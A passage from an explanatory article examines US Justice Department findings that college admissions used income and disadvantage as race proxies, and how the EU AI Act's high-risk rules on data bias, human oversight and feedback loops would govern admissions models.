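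The letter reproduces a simulation that the dean presented, in which a medical school admitted the top 5% of applicants. Underrepresented minorities made up 22% of the pool.

| How the simulated school ranked applicants | Minority share of the class | Average grades | Average MCAT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades and MCAT alone | 10.7% | 3.88 | 38.3 |
| Adjusted for disadvantage | 15.3% | 3.87 | 37.8 |
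| With double the adjustment | 22.7% | 3.83 | 36 |

The department takes this as evidence that the school designed the scale for its racial results. But income is only a rough proxy for race. According to the same letter, 27.1% of minority applicants and 12.6% of other applicants from 2011 to 2013 came from families with incomes below $50,000. Since minorities were only about a fifth of the pool, more than 60% of the low-income applicants were not minorities.

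The department's argument about the size of the admissions gap is stronger. Higher Ed Dive reports that, by the department's count, the school admitted almost 8% of Black and Hispanic applicants in 2024 and 1.4% of white applicants, a more than fivefold difference. If a school had picked students at random from the low-income applicants of 2011 to 2013, minority applicants would have been only about twice as likely as others to get in. A combination of eight measures could produce a gap larger than that, and Davis also looks for applicants who fit its mission, so the figures do not prove that application readers considered race. UC Davis (2026) strongly disagrees with the findings and says its process is individualized and based on merit.

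The U.S. Department of Justice sent Duke University's law school a similar letter in August, *United States' April 18, 2025 Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026). Duke had told application reviewers to consider weaker academic records in light of circumstances such as being the first in the family to attend college. The department called variables such as first-generation status and Pell grant eligibility "material race-related proxies", although Duke says in its policy that reviewers do not see applicants' racial data.

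The department also estimated that in 2025 a Black applicant was about 3.5 times as likely to be admitted as an Asian applicant with similar credentials. It argued that race-neutral factors could not explain this gap. If that is right, the gap is weak evidence against using Pell or first-generation status, because something else must have caused it. The letter mentions only law school admission test (LSAT) scores, college grades and race as inputs to the department's statistical models, so it is hard to tell how the department ruled out other race-neutral factors.

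The Justice Department also objected to the use of the terms "hardship", "disadvantage" and "distance traveled" at the University of California, San Diego's medical school, according to Higher Ed Dive. The federal health department, HHS (2026), accused Duke's medical school in September of using "race-revealing proxies". *Congress Considers Whether Rebranding Equals Reform* (Chavous, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 100 Justice Department investigations of university admissions.

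None of these findings is a court ruling. The department typically asks for a settlement and can sue if it doesn't get one. It relies mainly on the Supreme Court's 2023 warning that colleges may not do indirectly what they cannot do directly. But the same ruling let colleges consider what an applicant's background shows about the applicant (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Justice Department finds UCLA law school illegally used race in admissions*).

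Colleges can also point out that Students for Fair Admissions, the group that won the case, had proposed that Harvard favor economically disadvantaged applicants instead of using race. Under Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), a neutral policy is intentional discrimination only if an institution adopts it because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of that effect. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld an admissions policy at Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, that reserved places for top students from each middle school and gave credit for low family income. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, which left the decision in place but set no national precedent.

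The purpose of an income preference therefore seems to matter more than its racial effect. A college has a good defense if it favors low-income applicants because they benefit more from admission or because its model underrates them. Its defense is much weaker if staff tested several income measures and kept the one that resulted in the most minority admissions.

This complicates audits by race. In July 2025 the attorney general advised institutions with federal funding to check the racial effects of neutral criteria. Pillsbury's *US DOJ rescinds disparate impact rule* describes that advice as hard to reconcile with the department's later rule. Yet the Davis letter criticizes the University of California for judging its race-neutral policies by their racial results. Nixon Peabody notes that data can also be a college's best defence if they show that it applied neutral criteria consistently.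 Low-income applicants need audits by income, which are probably also less risky.

The larger danger for low-income applicants may be that colleges drop every measure of disadvantage to avoid an investigation. Duke told Open Campus that it was reviewing the findings and committed to following the law (*As Duke reviews federal discrimination claims, some worry the university might overcomply*, 2026). In the study by Jinsook Lee and colleagues, removing all background information from a model roughly halved the low-income share of its top-ranked applicants.

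Enforcement may change again. Harmeet Dhillon, who led the department's civil rights division during these investigations, announced her resignation in November 2026. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former DOJ Civil Rights Chief Says Division Exploring AI Use* (2026), she said that dozens of universities now send the division data every quarter and that its staff are exploring using AI to analyze it. On November 2, a federal judge had dismissed the department's lawsuit for Harvard's admissions records on procedural grounds.

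### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems intended to determine admission to educational institutions as high-risk. Any system on the Act's high-risk list that profiles individuals remains high-risk, even if it only prepares files for human readers. The Act also applies to companies outside Europe that put AI systems on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. An American vendor that sold an admissions model to a Danish university would therefore have to comply.

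Under Article 10, a developer must use training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The developer must also examine the data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The developer must identify any gaps in the data that would prevent compliance and work out how to address them. Missing outcomes for rejected applicants look like such a gap, since the model will go on to score similar people.

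Article 14 requires human oversight by staff who can understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too readily, and override or ignore its output. A four-minute check of a score, like the one at the University of Texas, might not be enough.

Article 15(4) covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the input for future operations, and must take suitable measures against any such loop. The provision does not ban feedback loops or set a maximum gap between groups.

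It is unclear whether a model that is retrained once a year and otherwise stays fixed "continues to learn". A model that updates itself after each decision does, but a college could argue that each yearly version is a new system. It is also unclear whether missing outcomes count as inputs. The Act defines "input data" as the data from which a system produces an output, and defines "training data" separately, so on a strict reading a rejected applicant's missing degree record is not an input. But most feedback loops in systems that learn work through later training data, so a rule about such systems would make little sense if it excluded that data. Article 10 addresses much of the same problem either way, because it applies to training data whether or not the system continues to learn.

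The Act also doesn't explicitly cover bias by income. The argument that it does is stronger than under American law, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects access to education and lists "social origin" and "property" as prohibited grounds of discrimination. But the Charter binds governments only when they apply EU law, and no court has yet settled how far it extends to admissions models. It is also unclear whether calibrated scores, like those of the Danish models, would count as biased under the Act if their errors still put less advantaged students at a disadvantage.

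None of these duties applies to admissions models yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists education among the delayed uses, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as December 2, 2027. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards they need, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

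Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This change matters most for audits by race or health, which use specially protected data. Family income is not specially protected, so colleges can audit by income under the ordinary privacy rules.

### One college under both systems

Suppose the invented college builds its own model and retrains it each year on the students it admitted. The table compares the college's legal position in an American state with no disparate-impact law of its own and in an EU country after the new date.

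| Issue | United States, December 2026 | European Union, from December 2, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The model rejects more low-income applicants | No federal civil rights duty to justify the gap | The college must check for bias that harms fundamental rights, but no fixed ratio applies |
| The college lacks outcomes for 1,000 rejected applicants | No specific duty to fill the gap | The college must identify the gap and decide how to address it |
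| Yearly retraining | No specific federal rule | The college must check the new data and, if Article 15(4) applies, reduce feedback loops |
| Human oversight | Optional | Suitable staff must be able to override the model |
| Extra weight for low income | Probably legal if the purpose is not racial, though the Justice Department may object | The Act does not forbid it, but national admissions law may |

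In the EU, the college would be both the developer and the user of the system, so it could not leave these duties to a vendor. The yearly updates would not usually require a new assessment if the college had planned them in the original one. An audit limited to admitted students would be poor evidence of compliance, because it can miss the harm to rejected applicants. The college could instead look for rejected applicants' results in national registers, put cautious bounds on its estimates of their chances of success, or admit a few of them at random. The Act does not require any particular method.

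A college that started using its model before December 2027 might be exempt from the duties for longer, because they generally apply to older systems only after a significant design change. Refitting the same weights each year might not count as such a change. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even without one. Software that only sets financial aid may fall outside the admissions category, even if small awards keep low-income applicants away.

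In the United States, the college could take the same steps voluntarily. The Government Accountability Office may find out how many colleges do so, but its inquiry creates no duties. To get outcomes that could correct its model, the college could admit some marginal applicants by lottery. This would probably carry the least legal risk, because the college would not have to consider anyone's race or income.
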